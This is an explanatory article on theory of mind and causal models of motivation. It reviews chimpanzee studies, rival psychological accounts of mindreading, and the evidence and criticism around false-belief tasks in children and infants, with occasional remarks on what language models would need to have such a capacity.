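# Theory of mind in AI systems: can a model work out why people act as they do?

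## What is theory of mind, and what is a causal model of motivation?

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute mental states, such as beliefs and desires, to others and to use those attributions to explain, predict or influence what they do. A driver uses it when she slows down because a pedestrian is looking at a phone and may not have noticed her car. Two psychologists introduced the term in a 1978 paper that asked whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind, and others soon asked the same about young children. AI researchers now ask it about language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

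A causal model of motivation is more specific than theory of mind. It represents what motivates people to act and how their actions would change if one of those influences changed. A person or a machine may predict people's behavior well without having such a model.

### Why "theory"?

Premack and Woodruff (1978) wrote that having a theory of mind means that "the individual imputes mental states to himself and to others". They called this a theory because nobody can directly observe another's mental states, and because attributing them can be used to predict behaviour. A theory in this sense need not be accurate or complete, and they left open whether a chimpanzee's would be. Its owner also need not be able to state it. They compared it to a grammar, which most speakers apply to new sentences without being able to write down its rules.

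"Does the Chimpanzee Have a Theory of Mind?" describes purpose or intention as the mental state that people attribute most widely, followed closely by knowledge, belief, doubt, guessing, pretending and liking. Attributions can also nest, as in "Mary knows that John thinks he will win", though people become uncomfortable at about four layers.

Premack and Woodruff tested Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee. They showed her short videotapes of a man in a cage struggling to get bananas that were out of reach, froze each tape in its last few seconds, and offered her two photographs, one of which showed a solution, such as the man stepping onto a box. The trainer left the room while she chose. Sarah picked the solution in 21 of 24 trials, and all three errors were on one problem, in which the man had to unload cement blocks from a box. Premack and Woodruff proposed that she attributed to the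 man a wish for the bananas and knowledge of how to get them.

They conceded that this experiment could not settle the question. Sarah might have recognised a familiar sequence of events and chosen the picture that completed it, without thinking about the man's mind. Or she might have chosen what she would do in his place. To test this second explanation, they filmed the same problems with a trainer she liked and with an acquaintance for whom she showed no affection. Sarah chose the good outcome in eight of eight trials for the trainer and in two of eight for the acquaintance, so her choices depended on who was in the cage. This is evidence against the idea that she simply chose what she would do herself, but her choices may reveal more about what she wanted to see than about what she thought the men would do.

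Premack and Woodruff said that an animal that understood only what others want would have a theory of motivation but not a theory of cognition. Thirty years later, Call and Tomasello (2008) reviewed the evidence and concluded that chimpanzees understand others' goals and what others see and know, but found no sign that they understand false beliefs. Eye-tracking experiments with apes have since reopened the question of false beliefs.

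### Beliefs, desires, motives and reasons

Suppose a woman leaves home to buy lunch and walks past a nearby shop, which is open, to one farther away. She may prefer the farther shop's food, or she may wrongly believe the nearby one is closed. Someone watching her would see the same walk in either case.

A belief is a state that represents the world as being a certain way. It can be false, and it comes in degrees. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) separates a belief's content (a way the world might be) from its strength (how probable the person thinks that is). The woman may be certain that the near shop is closed, or she may only suspect it and not think it worth crossing the road to check.

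Desire is harder to define. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held account is that to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring it about. A known flaw in this definition is that a nervous tennis player who believes a certain serve will end in a double fault may become disposed to serve that way without wanting to double fault. Rival accounts tie desire to pleasure, to things appearing good, to what keeps drawing one's attention, or to the learning that rewards produce in the brain. The common account is still instructive because it defines desire partly in terms of belief. An observer cannot infer what the woman wants from her walk without assuming something about what she believes.

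Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, between what a person knows (informational states) and how much she values different outcomes (motivational states).

An intention is a settled aim to do something. Once the woman is out of the door, for example, she intends to walk to the far shop. Philosophers disagree about whether intentions are anything more than beliefs and desires, according to *Desire and Motivation*, part of the online philosophy index PhilPapers.

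"Motive" is the broadest of these words. It covers whatever moves a person to act: a desire, goal, value, need, emotion or habit. Habit works differently from the rest. *Planning with Theory of Mind* (Ho, Saxe and Cushman, 2022) describes it as selecting whatever action has tended to bring good results before, without representing what the action will lead to. A habit can therefore outlast the desire it once served. In the shop story, the woman may once have liked the far shop's food and may still go there every day at noon out of habit, though she no longer likes it.

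A reason is a consideration that a person acts on, usually a belief paired with a desire. Philosophers distinguish normative reasons, which favour an action, from motivating reasons, for which someone acts (*Reasons for Action*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2016). If the woman wrongly thinks the near shop is closed, she would say she is walking on because it is closed, although nothing about the shop in fact favours the longer walk. Theory of mind is concerned with motivating reasons. Philosophers dispute whether these are mental states or the facts those states are about, but many hold that a fact does not motivate anyone by itself. In an example from PhilPapers, salmon on the table will not get me to eat unless I believe it is there and want some.

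### The causal graph

A person's perceptions, beliefs and desires form a chain of causes leading to her action, which researchers often draw as a graph with an arrow from each cause to its effect. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) gives a standard version. The state of the world and the person's position in it determine what she perceives. Her perceptions and her earlier beliefs determine what she believes now. Her beliefs and desires together determine her action, after she weighs what she hopes to gain against the distance, effort or time needed to get it.

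If a dark window leads the woman to believe that the near shop is closed, that belief and her wish for lunch together cause her to walk down the road. If she sees a lit window and correctly believes that the shop is open, she will walk past it only if she has a desire strong enough to outweigh the extra walk. Her behaviour is informative because of that extra walk. If the two shops were side by side, a mild preference or a whim would be enough to explain her choice.

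The graph is based on the assumption that people are roughly rational, meaning that they notice what is in plain view, revise their beliefs sensibly and choose efficient means to their ends. It has no arrow leading into desire, so it doesn't explain why she likes the far shop's food. It also leaves out wishful thinking, which would need an arrow from desire to belief, and habits that bypass both. A full causal model of motivation would include motives as variables, what produces and changes them, and how they combine with beliefs and costs to produce action. The belief–desire graph is the part of such a model that psychologists have worked out best.

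Some researchers, including Ho and colleagues, include a causal model in their definition of theory of mind. In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) treat a coherent causal model of how mental states generate behaviour as the defining feature. The broader definition used here requires only attributing mental states and using those attributions. Whether the attributions come from a causal model is a separate question to investigate. This difference in definition accounts for part of the disagreement about machines, since researchers can agree on a test result but disagree on whether it shows theory of mind.

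### Observing, intervening, and what would have happened

A causal model represents which variables produce which others. Ho and colleagues define a purely predictive model as one that gives an expectation about one variable given an observation of another. A causal model also gives an expectation about one variable when someone intervenes from outside to change another. The two expectations can differ completely. For example, seeing smoke in a room is a reason to expect a fire, but blowing smoke into the room does not start one.

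Suppose the woman carries a large bag whenever she plans to go to the far shop. Anyone who sees the bag can predict where she is going, but handing her a bag on another day would not send her there, because the bag is an effect of her plan and not its cause. Now suppose a neighbour tells her that the near shop is open, and she believes him. If she had been walking past because she thought it was closed, she will probably go in. If she prefers the far shop's food, she will thank him and walk on. Telling her the shop is open therefore separates two explanations that watching her could not. A change in the near shop's stock would also separate them. If it began selling the far shop's food and she knew this, a woman who preferred that food could stop there, but one who thought the shop was closed would still walk past.

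People act only when they have both the relevant belief and the relevant desire, so getting someone to act may require supplying both, while removing either is enough to stop her. *How to Change a Mind* (Wu, Schulz and Saxe, 2024) gives the example of keeping someone from going to the post office by telling her it is closed or by posting her parcel for her. The study tested whether people understand this asymmetry by asking how they would move snacks to lure a cartoon animal to a spot or away from one. Adults chose to change both belief and desire in 89% of cases when the aim was to bring about an action, and in 53% when it was to prevent one. Children aged eight to ten showed the same pattern, but those aged five to seven did not, although children usually pass the standard tests of theory of mind at four or five. The adults' 53% looks high, given that one change would have been enough,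 but Wu and colleagues point out that making both is a sensible precaution if interventions take little effort and sometimes fail.

A counterfactual question is about a past occasion, such as whether she would have stopped at the near shop yesterday if she had known it was open. To answer it, we infer the beliefs and desires she most likely had from what happened, change the one belief, keep the rest the same, and work out what she would have done. The answer can differ from what an intervention would show on a typical day. Perhaps she usually goes to the far shop for its food, so telling her the near one is open would usually change nothing. But yesterday she wanted only milk, which both shops sell, and walked on because she thought the near one was closed, so the information would have changed where she went. People seem to reason this way when they assign causes and blame. Gerstenberg's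 *Counterfactual simulation in causal cognition* describes a model that simulates how events would otherwise have gone. It predicts people's judgements of what caused a collision and of who is responsible when one agent helps or hinders another.

### Language models and the two questions

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, trained to predict text. Given a passage, it returns a probability for each token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Training adjusts the values so that the tokens that do come next in real text receive higher probabilities. The model can produce a whole answer by adding one token after another, and developers usually train it further to follow instructions. A researcher can give such a model the shop story, ask where the woman will go, and read off the probabilities of "near" and "far";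 Muchovej and colleagues did this with a story about a man choosing between a box and a basket of fruit. Many current models also take in images, but a model trained on text alone knows shops and windows only from descriptions. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) connects some of the errors that models make in stories about belief with such gaps, since a text-only model has never seen a transparent bag. A model trained to predict text could correctly predict where the woman will go with or without representing her beliefs and desires.

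A neighbour who has watched a woman walk past the near shop to the far one every day for a month can predict that she will do the same tomorrow without knowing why. If the near shop then hung out a large "open" sign, the neighbour's record would still point to the far shop, but whether the woman went there would depend on why she had been walking past the near one. Premack and Woodruff accepted that expectations in familiar situations often rest on association, and thought that a theory is most useful in new ones. Their 1978 definition of theory of mind mentioned only prediction, but Premack later described it as using states of mind to "predict and explain" behaviour (quoted in *Theory of mind in non-verbal apes*, 2001). In *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, Cuzzolin (2026) considers explanation the most important reason to give a machine this capacity, because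 systems that forecast movement from patterns cannot supply the reasoning behind it.

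## How do psychologists think people read minds?

Premack and Woodruff named the ability "theory of mind" after one possible explanation of it, that people hold a theory about minds. Psychologists and philosophers have since proposed several other explanations, and many of them now call the ability "mindreading". They disagree about how someone who watches a woman walk past an open shop concludes that she thinks it is closed. Each explanation also implies that a machine would need something different to draw the same conclusion.

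### A theory that children revise

Theory-theory is the view that people hold a theory of the mind, mostly without being able to state it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) gives a sample rule: if someone wants an outcome and believes an action will bring it about, then, other things being equal, they will decide to take that action.

The developmental psychologists Alison Gopnik and Henry Wellman think children arrive at such rules much as scientists arrive at theories. Their paper *Reconstructing constructivism* describes a child's theory as a causal model of the mind. The child considers several hypotheses at once and adjusts her confidence in each as evidence comes in, so she can keep a well-supported idea after one odd observation but not after a long run of them.

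Preschoolers in the United States, Australia and Germany learn in the same order that people can want different things, that people can believe different things, that someone may not know a fact, that someone may believe something false, and that people can hide what they feel. Chinese children understand knowledge and ignorance before differences in belief, and their parents talk to them more about knowing, while American parents talk more about thinking. Deaf children of hearing parents, who take part in much less conversation, need 12 to 15 years to complete steps that hearing children complete in five or six. Deaf children whose deaf parents sign with them show no such delay. Experience clearly matters, but these comparisons don't show what children learn from it.

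Experiments that control what infants experience are more informative. *Learning about the mind from evidence* (Meltzoff and Gopnik, 2013) describes a series that Meltzoff ran with Brooks. At twelve months, infants will follow the "gaze" of a blindfolded adult, as if she could see. After the experimenters repeatedly blocked some infants' own view with a blindfold for eight minutes, those infants stopped following the blindfolded adult. Infants who had only handled the blindfold on a table, or whose cloth had a window in it, kept following her. By eighteen months infants already know that blindfolds block sight, so Meltzoff and Brooks gave some of them a trick blindfold that looked opaque but was see-through up close. These infants did follow the blindfolded adult's gaze. A few minutes with a kind of blindfold they would not meet outside a laboratory had changed what they thought another person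 could see.

This is good evidence that infants learn about minds, but it concerns seeing, which is simpler than believing. Leslie (2000) argued that attempts to explain the concept of belief as a theory had failed. More recently, Apperly, Devine and Butterfill (2026) objected in *Mindreading as asynchronous coordination* that concepts and rules are not enough to work out which belief to attribute to someone. For example, the rule that people know what they have been told fails if the speaker was joking or the listener wasn't paying attention, and nobody could list all the exceptions.

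A machine with theory of mind in this sense would need a causal model in which beliefs and desires are variables, and it would have to revise that model when people acted in ways it had not predicted. Accurate prediction would not be enough. Gopnik and Wellman suggest that infants who expect certain behaviour may resemble the astronomer Tycho Brahe, who could predict the movements of the stars fairly well but could not explain them.

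### Using one's own mind as the model

According to simulation theory, much of mindreading works as it did for the infants in the blindfold experiments, who reasoned from their own case to someone else's. Robert Gordon and Jane Heal each proposed the modern version in 1986, and Alvin Goldman developed it further. A chess player who wants to guess her opponent's next move imagines having the opponent's position and aims, decides what she would do, and attributes that decision to the opponent. She does not need a rule about how people decide, because she can use her own ability to do it. Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols compared this to predicting how an aeroplane will behave by building a model and trying it, instead of calculating from aerodynamic theory.

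People's mistakes support this account. We tend to assume that others know what we know, which makes sense if we start from our own state of mind and have to make an effort to set parts of it aside. Evidence also comes from Huntington's disease, which damages a brain mechanism that is active both when people feel disgust and when they see a disgusted face. Patients have trouble feeling disgust and recognising it in faces, even though they can see the faces well and know what disgust is. However, they can still recognise disgust from other visual cues, so the philosopher Luca Barlassina concluded that people use both simulation and theory.

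Shaun Gallagher, another philosopher, objects that people's motives vary too much for this to work. If I run my own decision process in your place, I learn what I would do, which may not be what you would do. Simulation theorists answer that people perceive and reason in similar ways, and that where people differ, observers make the self-centred errors the theory predicts. This answer works better for some mental states than for others. Observers can use their own minds to judge what a dark shop window would lead someone to believe, but their own tastes are a poor guide to which shop's food she prefers.

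Heal herself limits simulation to reasoning. She thinks we can simulate someone's decision to phone a sushi restaurant if we know that they want sushi and believe the restaurant sells it, but that we can't simulate what a drug will do to their state of mind without information about the drug. Many influences on motivation, such as hunger or fatigue, seem to work more like a drug than like reasoning, so simulation could supply only part of a causal model of motivation.

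The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that "simulating" another person is a way of using a theory. If I imagine being a suspension bridge in a high wind, what I imagine depends on what I know about physics, and Dennett thought that imagining someone else's beliefs was no different. Heal and Goldman replied that a person needs a theory to simulate a bridge, but not to simulate another person, whose mind works in much the same way. Dennett was writing about people, but his objection also bears on machines. To simulate a person without a theory, a machine would need a decision process that works like a human one, and it would have to run that process on beliefs and desires it does not have while keeping its own goals out of the result. If it made decisions very differently from people, it would need a theory, just as a person does to imagine being a bridge.

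Most researchers now accept that people both theorise and simulate, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, but the evidence does not establish how much each contributes.

### Goals without beliefs

One-year-olds may understand actions without attributing mental states to anyone. György Gergely and Gergely Csibra call this the "teleological stance". The infant relates an action to its outcome and the physical constraints of the situation, and assumes that agents reach their goals by the most efficient means available. In *Teleological reasoning in infancy* (2003), Gergely and Csibra argue that people later apply the same principle to beliefs and desires.

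Gergely's *What should a robot learn from an infant?* describes an experiment in which twelve-month-olds watched an animation of a small circle repeatedly jumping over an obstacle to reach a large circle. After the obstacle disappeared, the infants looked longer at the familiar jump over empty space than at a new, straight path, which suggests that the needless jump surprised them. Another group had first seen the small circle jump when the obstacle stood behind it and blocked nothing. Those infants looked equally long at both paths, as though they had no idea what the circle would do next.

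Infants can also infer the situation or the goal from an action. When a barrier hid part of the scene, they inferred from the jump that an obstacle must be there. When a small ball went through a gap and a large ball, too big to fit, detoured around it, they took the large ball to be chasing the small one. Csibra and Gergely, in *‘Obsessed with goals’*, point out that such inferences always need an extra assumption, because many goals could explain one action and many actions could serve one goal. Here the assumption is that agents act efficiently, which later researchers expressed mathematically.

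Longer looking may have a simpler explanation. *Rational Imitation*, a paper in the journal *Infancy*, points out that goal-directed agents do not usually take detours, so infants may notice only that something abnormal has happened. This challenges the claim that they understand a choice between means. The second group in Gergely's experiment counts against the crudest version of this explanation, since those infants did not look longer at a jump over nothing. But they had already grown used to a circle that jumped for no reason. Liu and Spelke (2017) raise the related possibility that infants begin with simpler expectations, for instance that agents travel along flat surfaces facing their goals, and learn about efficiency later.

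A machine could meet the teleological standard by representing goals, obstacles and the effort each available route takes. It would understand a good deal of everyday behaviour. But it would misread the woman who wrongly thinks the near shop is closed, because it could not represent her mistake. Since that shop is open, her longer walk would look like an inefficient way to get lunch, and the machine would have to conclude that she wanted something only the far shop could provide.

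### Built-in mechanisms and two systems

Alan Leslie thinks that people represent beliefs using a specialised, innate mechanism. Its "theory of mind module" generates candidates for what someone might believe, and its "selection processor" picks one and suppresses the rest. The best evidence for an early mechanism comes from studies in which infants of about fifteen months seem to expect a person to act on a false belief, although researchers dispute what those studies show. Children cannot correctly answer spoken questions about false beliefs until about age four. Researchers who favour innate mechanisms attribute this delay to the language skills and self-control that the questions require.

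Gopnik and Wellman doubt that such demands could explain the long series of insights children gain, or why their order differs between countries. Apperly and colleagues point out that Leslie does not explain how the module comes up with its candidates, or how the processor chooses among them. Leslie and his co-workers did suggest that the processor consults a "learned database" of circumstances, but then much of what makes someone good at mindreading would lie in the database.

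Whether a capacity is innate matters less for a machine, because engineers could build in a mechanism like Leslie's, or training might produce one. The machine would need to keep its record of someone else's beliefs separate from its own record of the facts, and it would need some way to choose which beliefs to include.

Ian Apperly and Stephen Butterfill proposed in 2009 that people have two systems for reading minds. One is fast and takes little effort but is inflexible, and it tracks "belief-like" states that are simpler than beliefs. The other is slower and more flexible, and it handles actual beliefs. Suppose a man sees someone put a set of keys in a drawer. Knowing where he last saw the keys is usually enough to predict where he will look for them. But if the keys are his own and he mistook them for his sister's, he will not look in the drawer when he wants his own, so a simple record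 of what he saw and where would give the wrong prediction.

Having two systems would explain how infants could pass some tasks years before they can answer questions about belief. It would also fit the finding that some adult mindreading seems automatic, while other kinds get worse when people do a second task at the same time. Apperly and Butterfill now concede, in their paper with Devine, that their proposal has not explained how people attribute full beliefs. It still suggests that tests of machines need to include some cases like that of the keys, because a program that logged who last saw what, and where, could pass many tests of false belief.

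### Interaction, habits and stereotypes

Gallagher and the philosopher Daniel Hutto think that all these accounts treat people too much like spectators. In ordinary life we usually talk to someone, respond to her expression and ask what she is doing, rather than watch her in silence and infer her beliefs. Hutto adds that children learn to explain actions by hearing stories about people who act for reasons. Some evidence fits this view. Apperly and colleagues report that children do better on mindreading tests if their teachers often talk about mental states. They also report that when people guess what someone else was thinking, their accuracy often depends more on how well the two know each other than on any general skill.

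Neither finding shows that interaction can replace the attribution of mental states, since talking to people may just provide better evidence about them. People also read minds without interacting with anyone, such as when they wonder why a friend has not called or whether Tolstoy was consistent about Karenin's indifference to his wife.

On Gallagher's view, a machine would have to take part in exchanges with people, not just read or watch them. Hutto's view seems more favourable to language models, because their training text is full of stories about people's reasons. But children hear such stories from adults who question and correct them, and a model gets no such feedback from most of its training text.

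Pluralists, among them the philosopher Kristin Andrews, argue that attributing beliefs and desires is only one of many ways people predict one another. People also rely on roles, habits and traits. A diner expects the waiter to bring a menu because that is what waiters do. Someone whose colleague has been late all year expects him to be late tomorrow, and someone with a generous friend expects her to offer to pay. They can make these predictions without considering what anyone believes. People also use stereotypes about age, class or nationality in this way, though often less accurately.

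Such knowledge also helps with mindreading. Researchers have found that people who know more accurately which personality traits tend to occur together do better on difficult mindreading tests. But relying on this knowledge too much leads to bias, and knowing about waiters in general isn't enough to tell what a particular waiter is thinking now.

If the pluralists are right, people answer from patterns much of the time, so the common criticism that language models answer from patterns in text does not show that they fall short of people. Cases in which the usual pattern and a person's beliefs point to different actions are more telling, and a fair test would give them to people and machines alike. For example, a waiter who thinks a table has already ordered will not bring menus, and a diner who realises this can predict that. Still, a pattern does not explain why someone acts, just as the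 neighbour's month of watching did not explain the woman's walks.

### Why some adults are better at it

Almost everyone has the concepts of belief and desire by middle childhood, yet some adults are much better mindreaders than others. Apperly and colleagues therefore argue that having these concepts cannot explain the difference. General intelligence and self-control do not seem to explain it either. Children's scores on mindreading tests predict their later social skills even after researchers control for language ability and executive function, which includes self-control and working memory. The differences also persist over time, though only moderately. Across 76 studies that followed children as they grew, earlier and later scores had an average correlation of 0.40, so many children's rankings could still change.

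The evidence on adults is weaker. A review of 273 studies using 75 measures found that adults' scores on one mindreading test often did not correlate with their scores on another. This could mean that there is no single skill, or only that the measurements were poor, since many of the tests were too easy or unreliable. A newer test gives more reason to think that adults differ in a general skill. Young people from varied backgrounds wrote stories about social situations that mattered to them and decided which interpretations were correct. Among 2,612 adolescents and adults, scores on the nine stories reflected a single underlying ability. People did better when the writer resembled them, but this made the least difference to the best mindreaders. Part of their skill seems to be adapting to people unlike themselves.

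Apperly, Devine and Butterfill think mindreading is like choosing a present. In their example, a secretary named Bruno has to find a birthday gift for the head of his department. A few ideas come to mind. He thinks she would like a wine-tasting class best, but it might be awkward in an office where some people don't drink, so he buys opera tickets. A mindreader likewise considers a few thoughts or feelings the other person might have and picks the one that fits best. Experience with other people shapes both which possibilities come to mind and which one seems appropriate.

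One study asked groups of twenty young adults what a man in a picture was feeling as he sat with his daughter. With no background, 60% said he was focused on what she was saying, and 20% said he was worried about news he had to give her. When they first read that he had invited her out to tell her he was divorcing her mother, 80% said he was worried. Older adults more often saw him as angry and annoyed. The groups were small, but the results illustrate how much an answer can depend on background assumptions that the concepts of belief and desire don't supply.

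Apperly and colleagues draw a more contentious conclusion from this. They argue that because the evidence never fits only one set of mental states, and people are not fully rational, a good mindreader is in practice someone whose attributions would be accepted after discussion by other people, including the person whose mind is being read. They limit this claim to how we should judge performance, and leave open what makes an attribution true. The limit matters because a group can agree about why someone acted and be wrong. For example, the woman herself might agree that she walks to the far shop for its food when she now goes mostly out of habit.

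A machine could meet this standard by proposing interpretations that people find plausible and choosing the one they would settle on. Apperly and colleagues ask whether neural networks could propose the interpretations and more formal methods could choose among them. Such a system might be an excellent mindreader by their standard and still be wrong about the causes of behaviour whenever people in general are wrong about them.

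## What do false-belief tasks show, and what do their critics say?

Sarah the chimpanzee could have chosen the right photographs just by knowing how to reach bananas. Several philosophers, including Daniel Dennett, Jonathan Bennett and Gilbert Harman, raised this problem in their replies to Premack and Woodruff. Their replies led to a different test, which checks whether an animal understands false beliefs. If a man knows that his keys are in a drawer, an observer who also knows this can predict where he will go without considering what he believes. But if his sister has moved the keys without telling him, an observer who goes by where they really are will predict wrongly. To predict correctly, the observer seems to need to think about the man's belief.

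Phillips and Norby estimate in *Factive Theory of Mind*, based on a rough search, that well over 8,000 papers had used or discussed false-belief tasks by 2018.

### The standard tasks

Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published the first false-belief task for children in 1983. A boy named Maxi puts his chocolate in a kitchen cupboard and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves it to a drawer. The experimenter then asks where Maxi will look for the chocolate when he comes back. Wimmer and Perner tested children aged three to nine with two such stories. None of the three- to four-year-olds pointed to the right place in both stories, but 57% of those aged four to six did, and 86% of those aged six to nine.

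Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith simplified the story in 1985 and acted it out with dolls. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to her own box. The experimenter then asks the child where Sally will look for the marble. In their study, 23 of the 27 typically developing children answered correctly, as did 12 of the 14 children with Down syndrome, but only 4 of the 20 autistic children did. Researchers usually add control questions, such as where the marble is now and where Sally put it, to check that a child who answers wrongly has not just lost track of the story.

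In the unexpected-contents task, an experimenter shows a child a crayon box, lets her say it contains crayons, and opens it to reveal birthday candles. He then asks what someone who has not looked inside will think is in the box. He may also ask what the child herself thought before he opened it. Three-year-olds often answer "candles" to both questions, so they misreport even a belief they stated aloud a minute earlier.

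Wellman, Cross and Watson (2001), in *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development*, combined the results of 178 studies. At two and a half, children gave the wrong answer more than 80% of the time. At 44 months they were right about half the time, and from 48 months they did reliably better than chance. Each additional year nearly tripled the odds of a correct answer. Almost all the tasks offered two possible answers, so children who guessed would have been right half the time. Children aged 41 months or younger did worse because they consistently chose where the object really was.

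Children did about equally well whether Maxi was a doll, a drawing or a real person, and whether the experimenter asked where he would look or what he would think. They did better if someone moved the chocolate to trick Maxi, if they helped move it, or if the chocolate was gone by the time they heard the question. But these changes helped older children about as much as younger ones. Wellman and colleagues concluded that children's understanding of belief really changes at around this age. If three-year-olds already understood belief and only found the task confusing, an easier task should have helped them more than it helped older children, and at least one version should have brought them above chance.

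Wellman and colleagues also found that children were no better at reporting their own earlier false beliefs than at predicting someone else's. They took this as evidence against simulation theory, since people who use their own minds to understand others should understand their own beliefs first. Sobel's *Growing out of your own mind* (2023) repeated the comparison with 91 papers and datasets, and then with more than 1,200 children tested in one laboratory. Three-year-olds did slightly better on their own beliefs, while older children did slightly better on other people's. The argument against simulation is therefore weaker than it seemed, although simulation theorists still have to explain why the advantage reverses.

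### Do infants understand false beliefs?

In 2005, Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon reported that fifteen-month-olds could pass a false-belief test that did not require them to speak. The infants watched an actor put a toy in one place, and the toy moved to another while she was away. When she came back, they looked longer if she searched where the toy really was than if she searched where she had left it. According to *Interest contagion in violation-of-expectation-based false-belief tasks*, the usual interpretation is that the infants expected her to act on her false belief.

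Powell, Hobbs and colleagues (2017) point out that infants could pass some of these tests in a simpler way, by keeping track only of what other people know and don't know. An infant who realised that the actor did not know where the toy was might be surprised to see her go straight to it, even if the infant had no idea where she thought it was.

Other experiments measured where toddlers looked before someone acted. In an influential 2007 study, Victoria Southgate, Atsushi Senju and Gergely Csibra reported that two-year-olds looked in advance at the place where a person with a false belief would search. Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021), including Southgate and Csibra, repeated the study with 160 toddlers and the original materials in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*. Only about half the toddlers looked ahead to the right place even when they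 did not need to think about a false belief, so the replication could not show whether they understood one. Kampis and colleagues concluded that the 2007 study can no longer support the claim that toddlers understand false beliefs, but that their own results do not count against the claim either.

Many other replication attempts have failed or only partly succeeded. Dörrenberg, Rakoczy and Liszkowski (2018) gave 66 two-year-olds four kinds of test. They could not reproduce earlier results from a test of where children look before a person acts, or from one in which children communicated with an adult. *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development* (Zimmer, 2025) describes a review of 65 published and unpublished studies, in which failed and partial replications outnumbered full ones.

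Zimmer also took part in ManyBabies 2, a project in which researchers on both sides of this dispute designed an experiment together and ran it in 47 laboratories. They began by testing whether people distinguish knowledge from ignorance, which they expected to be easier than tracking false belief. In their animation, a bear chases a mouse, which runs through a forked tunnel and hides in a box at one exit, then moves to a box at the other. The bear either watches the mouse move or is away. The bear then enters the tunnel, and the researchers record which exit people look at while they wait for it to come out.

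The 703 adults did what the researchers predicted. They spent about 20 percentage points more of their looking time on the mouse's exit when the bear had seen the mouse move. For the 521 toddlers, aged 18 to 27 months, that share was about 10 points lower when the bear had seen the move. Nobody has a good explanation for this. The toddlers glanced back and forth between the mouse and the bear less than adults did while the mouse was changing boxes, so they may not have noticed what the bear could see. But toddlers who glanced back and forth more were no better at anticipating where the bear would go.

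Some recent evidence is positive. According to *Toddlers' social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs* (2022), toddlers judge people by what they were trying to do, even when a false belief about where a toy is prevents those people from helping. Moll, Ni and Stekeler (2022) suggest that toddlers can respond appropriately to a misinformed person they are dealing with, but cannot judge such a person's beliefs as observers until preschool age. This could explain why infants seem to succeed at some tasks long before they can answer questions about Maxi. However, one of the tests that Dörrenberg and colleagues could not replicate was interactive. The results for spoken questions are much more secure than those for infants, so the main dispute about older children is over what a correct answer means.

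### Could a simple rule be enough?

A child might have learned that people look for things where they last saw them. This rule gives the right answer for both Maxi and Sally, and children could learn it by watching people, without any idea of what a belief is.

One reply is that the rule does not work for the crayon box, since the person has never seen inside it. Children would need another rule for that task, perhaps that people expect boxes to contain what is pictured on them. Yet Wellman and colleagues found that the two kinds of task are almost equally hard at every age. This would be a coincidence if children had learned a separate rule for each, but it makes sense if both depend on understanding belief.

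A more troublesome possibility is that children reason that Maxi did not see the chocolate move, so he doesn't know where it is, so he will look in the wrong place. If there are only two places, this reasoning gives the correct answer, the cupboard. Adding a third place, where the chocolate has never been, separates this reasoning from an understanding of belief. With three boxes, children do not reliably choose the right one until they are six or seven, according to Medical Xpress' *Children do not understand concept of others having false beliefs* (2021). Wellman and colleagues cannot rule this explanation out, since 98% of the conditions they analysed offered only two answers.

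Sceptics also cite a version of the task in which Maxi watches his mother move the chocolate and so has a true belief. Three-year-olds usually pass it, but many four- and five-year-olds fail. Rakoczy and Oktay-Gür (2020) think that the question itself confuses older children. It is odd for an adult to ask where someone will look for a thing he has just seen put away, and a child who is good at working out what people mean may suspect a trick. This is plausible, but it does not explain why a third box makes the false-belief version so much harder.

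Quesque and Rossetti extended this kind of criticism to the whole field. In *What Do Theory-of-Mind Tasks Actually Measure?* (2020), they argue that people can pass most of the classic tests without representing anyone else's mental state, and some without representing any mental state at all. For example, a person may recognise a facial expression without working out what the other person thinks. False-belief tasks are less open to this objection than many others, since children cannot pass them by reporting where they themselves think the chocolate is. But children might still pass them by following a rule. This is also a reason for caution about language models, which now pass many of the standard stories and could have picked up such rules from text.

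### Memory, language and photographs

Children could also fail for reasons that have little to do with belief. Bloom and German (2000) point out that a child has to follow what two characters do, realise that Sally could not have seen the object being moved, and remember both where it was and where it is now. The child also has to understand that the question is about where Sally will look, not where she should look, and resist naming the object's real location.

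The wording of the question seems to matter. Westra, in *Talking about Minds*, describes an experiment by Michael Siegal and Karen Beattie in which three-year-olds tended to pass when asked where Sally would look first. They may have taken the usual question to mean where she would have to look to find her marble. Westra thinks young children understand belief but do not expect people to ask them about it until conversation teaches them to. This would explain why children tend to pass earlier if their mothers talk more about mental states or if they have older siblings.

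Memory and self-control are unlikely to be the whole explanation. In the studies that Wellman and colleagues relied on most, children answered 98% of the control questions correctly, so they knew where the chocolate was and where it had been. More evidence comes from Nicaraguan Sign Language, which deaf children began to develop after a school in Managua brought them together in 1977. Its first users had no signs for mental states. Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas found that these people consistently failed a non-verbal false-belief task even as adults, when they presumably had enough memory and self-control to pass it. Younger signers, whose version of the language was richer, usually passed. The older group did much better when retested several years later, after spending time with the younger signers.

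Westra thinks that the older signers had always understood belief and had learned only how to talk about it. But the task was non-verbal, so a lack of practice in conversation doesn't easily explain why they failed. The simpler interpretation is that talking about minds helped them reason about beliefs.

Deborah Zaitchik designed a different control in 1990. A child takes an instant photograph of a toy, and someone moves the toy while the picture is developing. The experimenter then asks where the toy is in the photograph. Like Maxi's belief, the photograph represents an object where it no longer is, but a photograph is not a mental state. Three-year-olds did no better on this task than on false-belief tasks. Their difficulty may therefore be with out-of-date representations of any kind, or with keeping two versions of a scene in mind at once.

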